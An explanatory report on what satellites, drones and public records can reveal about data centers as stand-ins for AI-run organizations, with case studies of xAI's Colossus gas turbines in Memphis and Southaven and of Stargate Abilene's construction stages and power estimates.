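# Physical footprints of AI-run organizations visible to remote sensing

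## What can be observed from a distance, and which organizations are in question

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, whether or not people carry them out. It does most of its work on computers, but that work still needs buildings, electricity, cooling, water, hardware and, in some trades, robots and freight. These things, with the heat and emissions they give off, make up the organization's physical footprint. Remote sensing means measuring this footprint by satellite, aircraft or drone, without the site's cooperation. Permits, utility bills, customs entries and licences held by third parties are a separate kind of evidence, here called external records, and often supply information that images lack. Both kinds of evidence are useful for checking what an organization reports about itself.

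As of December 2026, AI-run businesses are small, mostly shops and software firms working on rented computers. AI does not yet run any large organization on its own, so evidence about larger footprints has to come from human-run organizations whose product is mostly digital or whose sites need few workers. These include AI data centers, a spy agency, a bitcoin mine, a trading firm, online fraud operations and automated factories.

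The stand-ins are imperfect. An AI-run organization might do its computing in a data center, but one building can serve many tenants (organizations that rent computing in a data center they do not own). Measuring a stand-in shows how large a trace an activity leaves, but not who or what makes the decisions, because a chip gives off the same heat whether a person or an AI system ordered the calculation.

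### Why computing leaves a trace

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. A processor switches small currents on and off, and the resistance of its circuits turns their energy into heat. A negligible share leaves as light through optical fibre. A building that draws 100 megawatts (MW) around the clock therefore has to shed close to 100 MW of heat continuously, or its equipment will overheat. In a modern AI data center, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates and absorbs heat from the servers, then passes it to water, which releases it outdoors.

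Suppose that 100 MW leaves a site of 10 hectares, or 100,000 square metres. The average flow is

100,000,000 W ÷ 100,000 m² = 1,000 W/m²,

which is about the strength of midday sunlight under a clear sky. The proportions are realistic. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a facility in Ajman with exactly this capacity and footprint in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

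Very little of this heat reaches a thermal camera in orbit, because fans and cooling towers carry most of it off as warm air or water vapour. The roof radiates little of it. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, and a dark surface at 27 °C radiates roughly 460 W/m². To radiate another 1,000 W/m², it would have to reach about 127 °C, far hotter than any working roof.

In Phoenix, the air blown out by rooftop and yard condensers measured 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) warmer than the surroundings, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). At that temperature difference, removing 100 MW of heat takes roughly 6,000 to 11,000 cubic metres of air a second. Removing it entirely by evaporation would take about 40 litres of water a second.

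The warm air disperses quickly. Between June and October 2025, the Arizona researchers drove cars fitted with fast temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four facilities ranging from 36 to 169 MW. Downwind air averaged 1.3 to 1.6 °F (less than 1 °C) warmer, with a maximum of 4 °F, and the effect was detectable up to a third of a mile from the perimeter. For a remote observer, cooling equipment is often a better trace than the heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which introduces the research group's public database of large AI data centers, names this equipment as a key reason outsiders can discover these sites.

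### The instruments

Optical imagery records reflected sunlight, so it shows what someone has built. According to the Federation of American Scientists, picking out the main features of a very large data center requires a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel. Epoch AI buys images at 30 centimetres or finer to count the fans on each cooling unit, according to its *Methodology*. For cleared land and new roofs, it uses Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission whose 10-metre images are free and frequent. No optical image shows the chips, racks or workloads inside a finished building, although pictures taken during construction sometimes reveal the planned rack layout. Clouds and smoke block the view. A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars.

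Thermal imagery records the infrared radiation that the ground and buildings emit, so it shows what is warm and therefore probably running. eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging* describes several problems with converting this radiation to temperature. Clouds block most of it, the viewing angle changes the reading, and different materials emit different amounts at the same temperature, so a bare metal roof can look colder than the concrete beside it.

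Thermal images from satellites have become much more detailed. *HeatMat* (2026), a study simulating heat in cities, gives the thermal pixel of the American Landsat satellite as 100 metres, with an image every 16 days. The British company SatVu sells images at 3.5 metres from its HotSat satellites. UP42's *SatVu*, the product page of an imagery marketplace, lists a daily revisit, separate day and night modes and scenes of 4.5 by 3.5 kilometres. The sample picture on the page shows a data center in Abilene, Texas. SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first pictures from a third satellite in December.

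Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, which lets them work at night and through cloud. In November 2026 the Finnish company Iceye announced a satellite designed for 11-centimetre resolution (Jewett, 2026, *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*). Radar detects shapes, metal objects, vehicles and small shifts of the ground between passes, but not temperature. The Federation of American Scientists still lists the use of radar on data centers as a topic for future research.

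VIIRS, a coarser sensor on American weather satellites, maps artificial light every night. In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA programme that connects the agency's satellite data with users, Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin-Madison describe how these maps revealed the extent of the Houston power cut of February 2021. Night lights can therefore show a blackout or a floodlit building site, but not whether a data center's servers are busy or idle, because the lights in its car park look the same either way.

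Spectrometers such as TROPOMI, on the European satellite Sentinel-5P, measure nitrogen dioxide from the wavelengths of sunlight that it absorbs. Burning fuel produces nitrogen dioxide, so these instruments are relevant where a site generates its own power from natural gas. When a data center draws power from the public grid, the resulting pollution is emitted at power stations elsewhere.

How useful these instruments are depends on how many of their pixels fall on the target. The pixel counts below are for the ten-hectare site in the earlier example.

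| Instrument | Pixel size | Pixels on a 10-hectare site | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial optical | 30 cm | about 1.1 million | about daily, to order |
| Sentinel-2 optical | 10 m | 1,000 | about 5 days |
| HotSat thermal | 3.5 m | about 8,200 | daily, to order |
| Landsat thermal | 100 m | 10 | 16 days |
| Iceye radar (announced) | 11 cm | about 8 million | to order |
| VIIRS night lights | 500 m | less than half of one | nightly |
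| TROPOMI nitrogen dioxide | 5.5 × 3.5 km | about 1/190 of one | daily |

### Does a site exist, and is it running?

Four questions apply to any site, declared or suspected: does it exist, is it running, how much is it doing, and whose is it?

Images are best at showing that a data center exists. Epoch AI recognizes a modern AI data center by the presence together of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW. At 1 MW, however, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or mid-size office, and at 100 kW the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

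The 10 MW figure comes from a single open analysis, and it applies to telling data centers from other buildings in an image someone already has. Searching a country from scratch is harder. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that it is feasible even for very large sites, because their buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI usually starts with news, company announcements or earlier research and then looks at the imagery. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Even after a data center is found, satellite images are unlikely to show whether it is for AI, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

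The task is easier when a company has announced the site. For Khazna's Ajman project, free and archival images were enough to contradict a press release about construction. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before is consistent with this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The opening date also slipped. The first announcement promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, while the April update put the end of an initial phase in December 2026.

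It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running, since its exterior hardly changes after completion. Parked cars suggest only that staff are present. Thermal imagery is the natural tool, and Friedland and Holloway give the example of a Landsat image in which a data center in Atlanta is visibly warmer than its surroundings. But warmth alone is weak evidence, because large roofs and paved yards heat up in the sun whatever goes on inside.

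A 2026 dispute shows how easily the two causes are confused. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) linked data centers to higher land surface temperatures nearby, by 2 °C on average and sometimes by as much as 9 °C. It used satellite data with a resolution of 500 metres for 8,472 locations outside cities. *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026) replied that concrete roofs and car parks could account for the whole increase, and that most of the facilities in the sample were small, around 10 to 20 MW. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which sells certification and training to data center operators, but arithmetic supports the objection. Spread over one 500-metre pixel, 15 MW comes to 60 W/m², a small fraction of midday sunlight, and moving air carries most of that heat away. The Phoenix measurements, made around larger facilities,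 showed average air warming of less than 1 °C.

A better test compares the same building's temperature at different hours. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly, whereas an empty building's temperature would rise and fall with the sun. The HotSat satellites suit such comparisons. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* entry for HotSat-2 lists a sun-synchronous orbit that crosses the equator at local noon, and a satellite in such an orbit passes over the night side about twelve hours later.

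SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) includes an image of activity at a Cuban oil refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. A refinery has furnaces and flares, which are hotter than servers, so the image does not show how well thermal imaging works on a data center.

### How much is it doing?

Answering this question requires a few units. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment alone uses: servers, storage and network switches. Facility power is the figure for the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Their ratio is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

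PUE = facility power ÷ IT power.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is usually averaged over months of actual consumption. Epoch AI instead uses a "peak PUE", the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity, and assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better information. Across the 96 sites in its database, it counts 15.1 gigawatts of IT capacity and 19.6 gigawatts of facility capacity, a ratio of 1.3. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

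Computing capacity has its own unit, the H100-equivalent: the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used AI processor introduced in 2022, that would match the peak performance of whatever chips a site contains. Epoch AI sets one H100-equivalent at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. To get there from electricity, an analyst first works out how many chips the IT power could feed. Each chip needs more than its own rated power, because the server around it and the network between servers also draw current. For some servers Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74:

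number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵).

With a PUE of 1.3 on top, each watt in a chip means about 2.3 watts at the site's electricity meter.

Each step in estimating computing power from an image adds error. Epoch AI estimates IT power from the number and size of cooling units, and believes that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true capacity is probably between about 71 and 140 MW. At average use of 60% to 80%, the actual draw would be between 43 and 112 MW.

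The type of chip also matters. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has the most IT power in the database, at 1,037 MW, and 818,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 790 per megawatt. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,180 per megawatt. An analyst who did not know which chips were inside would estimate between about 34,000 and 130,000 H100-equivalents at work. The errors will seldom all be in the same direction, so the true uncertainty is smaller than this fourfold range, but it is still large compared with most changes in a firm's business.

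No fixed ratio links the amount of computing at a site to an organization's activity, such as loans approved, messages sent or products designed. The same machines can train a new model in the morning and answer customers in the afternoon, and an organization could double or halve its transactions without any change visible to a satellite. Ostrovsky estimates that one 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. At that rate, 1 MW would cover about 1.7 million prompts an hour. It would cover far fewer tasks by AI agents, which involve more reading, reasoning and writing, and better software keeps changing the rate. Output can be estimated from electricity use only where the whole site does one known kind of work, as in bitcoin mining.

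### Whose is it?

Attribution means establishing which organization is responsible for an observed trace. The design of a building can point to its owner or developer. Epoch AI identified an Amazon data center in Madison County, Mississippi, partly by comparing it with one that the company had built in Indiana. But other organizations may own or use the chips inside. Epoch AI records the owner of the chips separately from their user, and notes that the chip owner need not own or operate the facility. It names users for 71 of its 96 sites, each with a label of "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Even where it knows the users, it sometimes cannot tell how much of the site each one occupies, because AI companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

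This matters most for AI-run organizations, since the existing ones are tenants. A firm whose agents keep ten chips busy, each rated at about 1 kilowatt, accounts for roughly 23 kilowatts at the meter by the factors above. In a 100 MW data center that is about 0.02% of the load, far below the error of any estimate from an image, and the building would look the same if the firm closed. Finding such a tenant requires a contract, an invoice or the landlord's logs.

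## xAI's Colossus: gas turbines counted from the air

A data center that generates its own electricity leaves a much larger trace than one that buys power from the grid. The best-documented example is Colossus, a group of AI data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, that run the chatbot Grok. They were built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. People run xAI, so Colossus is another stand-in for an AI-run organization. It is a useful test of whether outsiders can check statements about a site against images, because the statements were about gas turbines, which are easy to count.

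### Fifteen turbines or thirty-five

xAI set up its first data center, Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory in South Memphis in 2024. It wanted about 150 MW of electricity, but in August of that year the city's utility could offer only 50 MW, according to Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, an investigation for TIME magazine. The company made up the difference with 35 gas turbines, which had a combined capacity of 421 MW.

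Gas Outlook reported that in January 2025 xAI applied for air permits for 15 turbines that it said would be permanent. In April the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said only 15 of the 35 turbines were in use and that they were for backup.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm that opposed the turbines, had the site photographed from a plane on 31 March 2025, and the pictures show 35 turbines. In April it released thermal images in which 33 of the 35 were giving off heat, and said that nearly all of them were running despite local officials' claims (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2025).

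According to the Federation of American Scientists, a gas turbine can be recognized from above by its cylindrical exhaust stack and the square grey filters over its air inlet, and turbines usually stand in neat rows facing the same way. The backup generators nearby are smaller, plain boxes. A turbine's visible features don't change when it starts, so a photograph of 35 turbines is consistent with both the mayor's statement and the law firm's. The evidence that turbines were running comes from the thermal images.

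Heat can distinguish between the two accounts because a turbine concentrates it. A 16 MW turbine that is 35% efficient releases about 30 MW of waste heat, nearly all of it through one stack, in exhaust at around 500 °C. Metal at 400 °C radiates about 25 times as much per square metre as a roof at 27 °C. The data hall next door gives off only mildly warm air. A photographer in a small plane with a handheld thermal camera could therefore tell which turbines were hot, but not how hard the computers were working.

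A hot stack does not show how much power a turbine is producing, because a turbine is also hot at half load or a few minutes after it stops. One flight also covers only one moment, so 33 hot stacks contradict "only 15 in use" for that day, but not for the whole spring. If the turbines were all the same size, 15 could supply about 180 MW and 33 about 397 MW. The 217 MW difference is larger than the 150 MW the site was drawing from the grid by May.

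In spring 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group whose largest investor is xAI, published *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. It describes the turbines as the power supply for the first group of chips before the grid connection was ready. This description supports the images on that point and is hard to reconcile with the mayor's description of the turbines as backup.

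The images are consistent with xAI's permit application, which covered only the turbines meant to stay. Willison (2025) quotes a webinar argument made on the company's behalf that temporary sources need no permit for up to 364 days. County officials also said the temporary units needed none. xAI and the Chamber said that the turbines were legal and produced negligible pollution. Brent Mayo, xAI's local representative, told a permit hearing in April that cleaner replacements would make the site "the lowest-emitting facility in the country". The Federation of American Scientists calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of xAI's permits, but this is true only if temporary turbines need permits, and counting turbines cannot show whether they do.

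Later images confirmed that xAI had removed turbines, as its side had announced. According to the Chamber, the company would remove turbines over two months, keep about half of the operating ones until a second substation was ready in the autumn, and then use those for backup. In July the county permitted 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12, which the Federation takes as a sign that xAI was keeping to its permit. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility* reports that equipment lists from legal disclosures also show 12, at roughly 16 MW each. The satellite image is an ordinary optical one, so it shows that the extra turbines were gone but not how many of the 12 were running.

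### A thermal drone in Southaven

Meanwhile, xAI was building a second, larger data center, Colossus 2, a few miles away. It put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to a complaint by the civil rights organization NAACP (2026), xAI installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit.

The Southaven plant occupies 114 acres behind fences and trees, and most residents had never had a good view of it. In late January 2026 Evan Simon, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, flew a thermal drone beside it. Gillies describes the flight in *Inside the reporting*. Simon had qualified for a drone operator's licence months earlier, and he rented a high-end thermal model of the kind that utility inspectors and search teams use. He needed a legal take-off point from which he could see both the plant and the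 drone. A nearby park was unsuitable because the height limit there kept the drone too low to see over the trees. Krystal Polk, who owned a house across the street, offered her backyard. A winter storm delayed the flight by nearly a week, but the sky was clear on the day.

The exhaust stacks stood out immediately. Simon showed the images to three experts to establish how many turbines were running, including Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). After those conversations, Floodlight was confident that at least 15 were running. xAI did not reply to several requests for comment.

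The drone's thermal images gave only a minimum count of the turbines running at one moment. Emails between xAI's consultants and Mississippi regulators confirmed that 27 turbines were on the site. Other public records showed that 18 of them had been used since at least November, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. The drone count is compatible with these records, since a turbine used in November could be idle on a particular day in January. Without the records, someone looking at the thermal images could not have ruled out that xAI had switched the turbines on only that week.

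The method depends on having someone near the site and neighbours willing to help. A satellite may be able to replace the drone for this kind of target. The plaintiffs in the later lawsuit say each turbine is over 100 feet (30 metres) long, or almost nine pixels in the 3.5-metre thermal images SatVu sells. Turbines that size should be distinguishable, though a single stack would fill only about one pixel and closely spaced units could blur together.

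### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

By the time of Floodlight's flight, regulators disagreed about the law, not the number of turbines. The federal Clean Air Act requires permits for large stationary sources of pollution. On 15 January 2026 the EPA issued a rule restating its view that combustion turbines count as stationary sources even when they are portable. The agency wrote that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all".

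The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality disagreed. It classed the Southaven turbines as mobile units under state law because they sat on tractor trailers, and it exempted them from permits while their use was temporary. DeSoto County News reported that the department at first took "temporary" to mean less than a year. The department told Floodlight that the new federal rule changed nothing in Mississippi. The EPA declined to discuss enforcement and said permits were up to state and local authorities.

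The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026. In May it asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued, arguing that machines weighing 200,000 pounds each are not mobile in any useful sense, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). xAI moved to dismiss the case in June, arguing that the turbines are mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that such lawsuits by private groups are unconstitutional.

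The US Justice Department, citing national security, asked to join the case and end it. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and a senior Pentagon official also asked the court to dismiss it, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Reeves warned that shutting off the turbines would disrupt the state's economy and pointed to xAI's $20 billion investment there.

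On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the federal government could take part in the lawsuit but could not end it against the plaintiffs' wishes (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October, Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026, relaying reports by CNBC and TechCrunch). The case now goes forward, and neither ruling decides whether xAI broke the law.

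The plant kept growing. In March 2026 Mississippi granted a permit for 41 permanent turbines, and xAI plans to use its mobile turbines until the permanent plant is ready in early 2027. The law firm reported six more turbines in May, and Route Fifty reported a total of 57 in June. In July, WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution* reported 59, with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts.

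### Nitrogen dioxide measured from orbit

The turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), a mixture of nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide. Satellites can measure the nitrogen dioxide. In 2025, two university teams studied how Colossus 1 affected air quality and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

At TIME's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared American and European satellite data from before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide levels in South Memphis rose by 3%. Peak levels rose by 79% immediately around the data center and by 9% in Boxtown, a nearby neighbourhood. The researchers attributed the changes to gas-burning sources in the area, including xAI's turbines and heavier use of the nearby Allen power plant.

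A team at the University of Memphis found that the turbines "had not measurably degraded air quality" in the surrounding neighbourhoods. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues studied Boxtown, which they place 4 km east of the site, and Riverview, 11 km to the northeast. They also used satellites, but to measure fine particles, and found no significant change after 1 September 2024. For nitrogen dioxide, they used a computer model of how the turbines' emissions spread, and the modelled concentrations were well below national limits.

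The two studies therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Nitrogen dioxide can peak much higher beside the turbines and still stay within the legal limit 4 km away. The particle comparison was also unlikely to detect the turbines' effect, because the team's model predicted an increase of only about 1%.

A more serious weakness of the Memphis model is that it relied on the company's technical details and information about how many turbines were running at any one time, a number the thermal images had called into question. If twice as many turbines run as a model assumes, their contribution to the pollution roughly doubles. The Daily Memphian included this caveat in its headline, *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true*.

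An accredited laboratory compared the model's predictions with air measurements, and they matched closely for nitrogen dioxide and several other pollutants. But the test lasted two days in June 2025, when xAI was already removing turbines. It was apparently the test that the city of Memphis commissioned and, according to MLK50, called "only a snapshot in time".

The Tennessee analysis used independent measurements, but the published account mentions no comparison with similar places that had no new turbines. A 3% change in the average could come from weather or traffic. The 79% figure is for peaks, which vary more than averages and can depend on a few calm days when pollution builds up. The Allen plant is so close that its emissions would be hard to separate from xAI's in satellite data.

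A study of larger sources gives an idea of what these satellites can resolve. Kuhlmann, Koene and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal variability of NOx emissions from power plants*, used TROPOMI to estimate the 2021 emissions of 18 power stations in Europe and the United States, all of which emitted more than 3,000 tonnes of NOx a year. The method takes a slice across the plume downwind of the plant and calculates how fast the pollutant is passing through it:

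emission rate = c × u × q.

Here q is the mass of nitrogen dioxide per metre of plume, u is the wind speed, and c corrects for nitric oxide, which the method does not measure, and for NOx that has broken down since it left the stack. With 10 grams per metre, a wind of 5 metres a second and a correction of 3, the source emits 0.15 kilograms a second, or about 4,700 tonnes a year. In the version of the method that performed better, the correction ranged from 2.4 to 6.6, depending mostly on the wind, so an error in the assumed chemistry can affect the estimate more than an error in the measurement.

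Kuhlmann and colleagues' annual estimates averaged 9% above reported emissions when they counted every large source within 30 km, but 34% above when they counted only the power station. Nearby plants can badly distort the result. For one satellite pass over the Hunter station in Utah, the method gave a rate of 36,700 tonnes a year, about twice what Hunter and a neighbouring plant together reported. Cloud and interference from other sources left between 38 and 170 usable passes a year at each plant, few of them in winter.

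Small sources can go undetected. On a day when the Miami Fort station in Ohio was emitting the equivalent of 2,300 tonnes a year, in a fairly strong wind, no plume was discernible. The 35 turbines at Colossus 1 could emit roughly 1,100 to 1,800 tonnes (1,200 to 2,000 US tons) a year, according to TIME, so a single TROPOMI pass would probably have missed them. Averaging many passes can reveal weaker sources, but Boxtown is only about one pixel from the data center and Memphis has plenty of other pollution, so the 2025 data could not have settled the argument.

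Southaven is a much better target. WPLN reported that xAI's own emission data imply about 4,400 US tons of NOx a year from the 59 turbines, and that an analyst who identified the turbine models in aerial images estimated closer to 5,300. That is about 4,000 to 4,800 tonnes, well within the range of the power stations that Kuhlmann and colleagues studied.

Two studies in 2026 detected the plant from orbit using TEMPO, an American instrument that has measured nitrogen dioxide every hour of daylight since 2023. TROPOMI passes only once a day. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) rotated each hourly image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged the images over two-week periods from August 2025 to August 2026. This makes a faint plume add up while unrelated pollution blurs. In tests on American power stations with monitors in their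 stacks, the method's estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average. An analyst can correct for that average, but the factor varied from 1.44 to 1.89 between sites.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) compared nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines with the amount in a reference area 10 to 20 km away, a comparison the Tennessee figures lacked. The reference area was weighted to resemble the inner area in land use, traffic and earlier pollution. In TROPOMI data, the difference between the two areas stayed between 0.05 and 0.21, in the study's units, from 2019 to 2025. In 2026 it was 0.79 higher than in the previous two years (uncertainty range 0.54 to 1.05). The median change at 655 other places in the country was 0.01, so nationwide weather or a revision of the satellite data cannot explain the rise. TEMPO also recorded an increase, mostly north of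 the turbines and extending into Tennessee.

This is strong evidence, obtained without the company's help, that the Southaven turbines had a measurable effect. It does not settle the older argument about Colossus 1, which had fewer turbines in a more polluted area. It also does not show the concentration that residents breathe, because a satellite measures the pollutant through the whole depth of the lower atmosphere, not just at ground level.

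Nitrogen dioxide is also a poor measure of how much electricity a plant produces. According to Willison, catalytic filters on the exhaust could cut the Memphis turbines' NOx from 9 parts per million to 2 for the same amount of power. The planned changes at Southaven could also cut NOx far more than electricity output. The law firm calculates that the 59 turbines would release 7 to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year if they ran all the time, and xAI estimates more than 6 million in its application for the 41 permanent turbines. Greenhouse gas emissions rise and fall with the amount of fuel burned, so electricity output may not change much. But xAI estimates just over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants of all kinds in the same application, less than a third of the temporary turbines' NOx alone. Once the permanent plant takes over, an observer relying on nitrogen dioxide could wrongly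 conclude that most of the data center had shut down.

### If the site had drawn only on the grid

If Colossus 2 depends on its on-site turbines in Southaven, it cannot draw more than their 1.4 gigawatts for long, which gives observers an upper limit on its electricity use. Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW of IT power implies about 1,230 MW of facility power at the database's average ratio of 1.3. That fits within the limit and leaves a modest reserve for turbines under repair. Floodlight's thermal images do not show how much of the turbines' capacity is in use, because they date from January 2026, when the site had only 27 turbines.

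Turbine heat is weaker evidence where a site also has grid power. Colossus 1 now has about 300 MW from the grid and about a dozen turbines, which at 16 MW each could add about 190 MW. Hot turbines there still show that the site is generating electricity, but cold ones would show very little, since the data center could be running at full speed on grid power.

If xAI had bought all its power, the main visible electrical equipment would have been substations, whose size gives a rough estimate of their capacity. The Memphis utility had published a rating of 150 MW for one new substation at Colossus 1, and satellite images showed a third substation of about the same size. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that the third could also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's announcement. But a transformer looks the same in an optical image whether it is idle or at full load,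 and it has no exhaust stack for a thermal camera to detect.

Nitrogen dioxide measurements would not have helped either. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which generates the region's electricity, serves 10 million people, and satellite data cannot show which customer's electricity produced a particular plume. Fu and Sun had this problem on a smaller scale when they could not separate the emissions of xAI's turbines from those of the Allen plant.

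Without turbines there would also have been no dispute over turbine permits, no emails with state regulators about them, and no official count to challenge with a photograph. The utility would still have known how much electricity the site used, but according to Chow, it had signed a non-disclosure agreement with xAI. Outsiders would have had to estimate the site's power use mainly from its cooling equipment, a method that gave Epoch AI a range of about 200 to 500 MW for Colossus 1.

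## Stargate Abilene: estimating electricity use from cooling equipment

Most large data centers have no turbines to count, so outsiders estimate their electricity use mainly from the cooling equipment, which usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI uses the size and number of these machines to estimate a site's electrical and computing capacity. Electrical capacity is the most power a site could use, so actual use on a given day may be lower.

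Stargate Abilene in Texas is a good place to test the method. The developer Crusoe built eight data center buildings there, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe and Oracle have published figures for the site, so outsiders can compare them with estimates from images.

### Finding and recognizing a site

Abilene was easy to find because Epoch AI had already listed it in an older database of computing clusters. A New York Times report led the group's analysts to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, and they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park. If the analysts know only the county, they look through images for freshly cleared land or use AI tools to find a document with the address.

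From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse, with a large, flat, pale roof, but its surroundings are more distinctive. A building with only trucks and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, appear as blocks topped by a row of fans, each several feet across. Air-cooled chillers blow outside air over coils of refrigerant and have many small fans, which can be told apart only in the sharpest images. Abilene's chillers have 24 fans each. Backup generators are narrow boxes in regular rows, without fans. American substations are open grey lots with steel frames and transformers, while those in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors.

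Generators and substations also give a rough idea of a site's power. Backup generators usually burn diesel and pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air permit, which lists the number and size of the generators they plan to install. Operators often install enough to run the whole site at peak demand, but some of the largest AI data centers have much less backup capacity, so counting their generators would underestimate their power. Using a substation's capacity can lead to an overestimate, since it may also serve neighbouring buildings or a later expansion.

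Permit applications often contain other useful information, such as the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. The application for Abilene's first two buildings includes blueprints. But state and local laws differ, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out, and not all construction records are public. Permits also describe what companies plan to build, which can change.

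### Construction stages as evidence

The Federation of American Scientists divides data center construction into eight stages: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, cooling and substation installation, and commissioning. A series of images gives approximate dates for most of them.

Because the stages come in a fixed order, a photograph of an early one can contradict a claim about a later one. Khazna's data center in Ajman is the clearest example. An image taken 18 days before the company reported complete steel structures shows unfinished foundations. A very fast crew might have caught up in that time, but the next two images, from 28 May and 10 June 2025, rule that out because they show pale slabs, probably concrete, still being laid over a dark foundation layer. Unless Khazna meant something other than the building's frame, the announcement was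 months early. The roof was well advanced by 13 November.

Khazna's original schedule was also doubtful, since it called for completion within 15 months and, according to the Federation, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Work can also stop partway. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that the phase will finish later than planned.

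Land clearing for the first two buildings began around the end of May 2024. Images are least useful for establishing when a building starts operating, because the last stage, commissioning, happens mostly indoors. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, draws much of its evidence for that stage from company statements and official filings.

| Buildings | Estimated start of operation | Main evidence | Total IT power |
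|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | Finished exterior, neatly parked cars, Crusoe's announcement four days later | 103 MW |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | Completion date in a state filing, finished exterior in January | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | Finished exteriors in March, Oracle's statement in April | 412 MW |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | Oracle's call with investors | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | Comparison with Building 3 | 824 MW |

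Buildings 3 and 4 already looked complete on 24 March 2026, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. A month later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational in Abilene, which is about the IT power of two buildings. An analyst who assumed in March that every finished-looking building was operating would have estimated about twice the site's working capacity.

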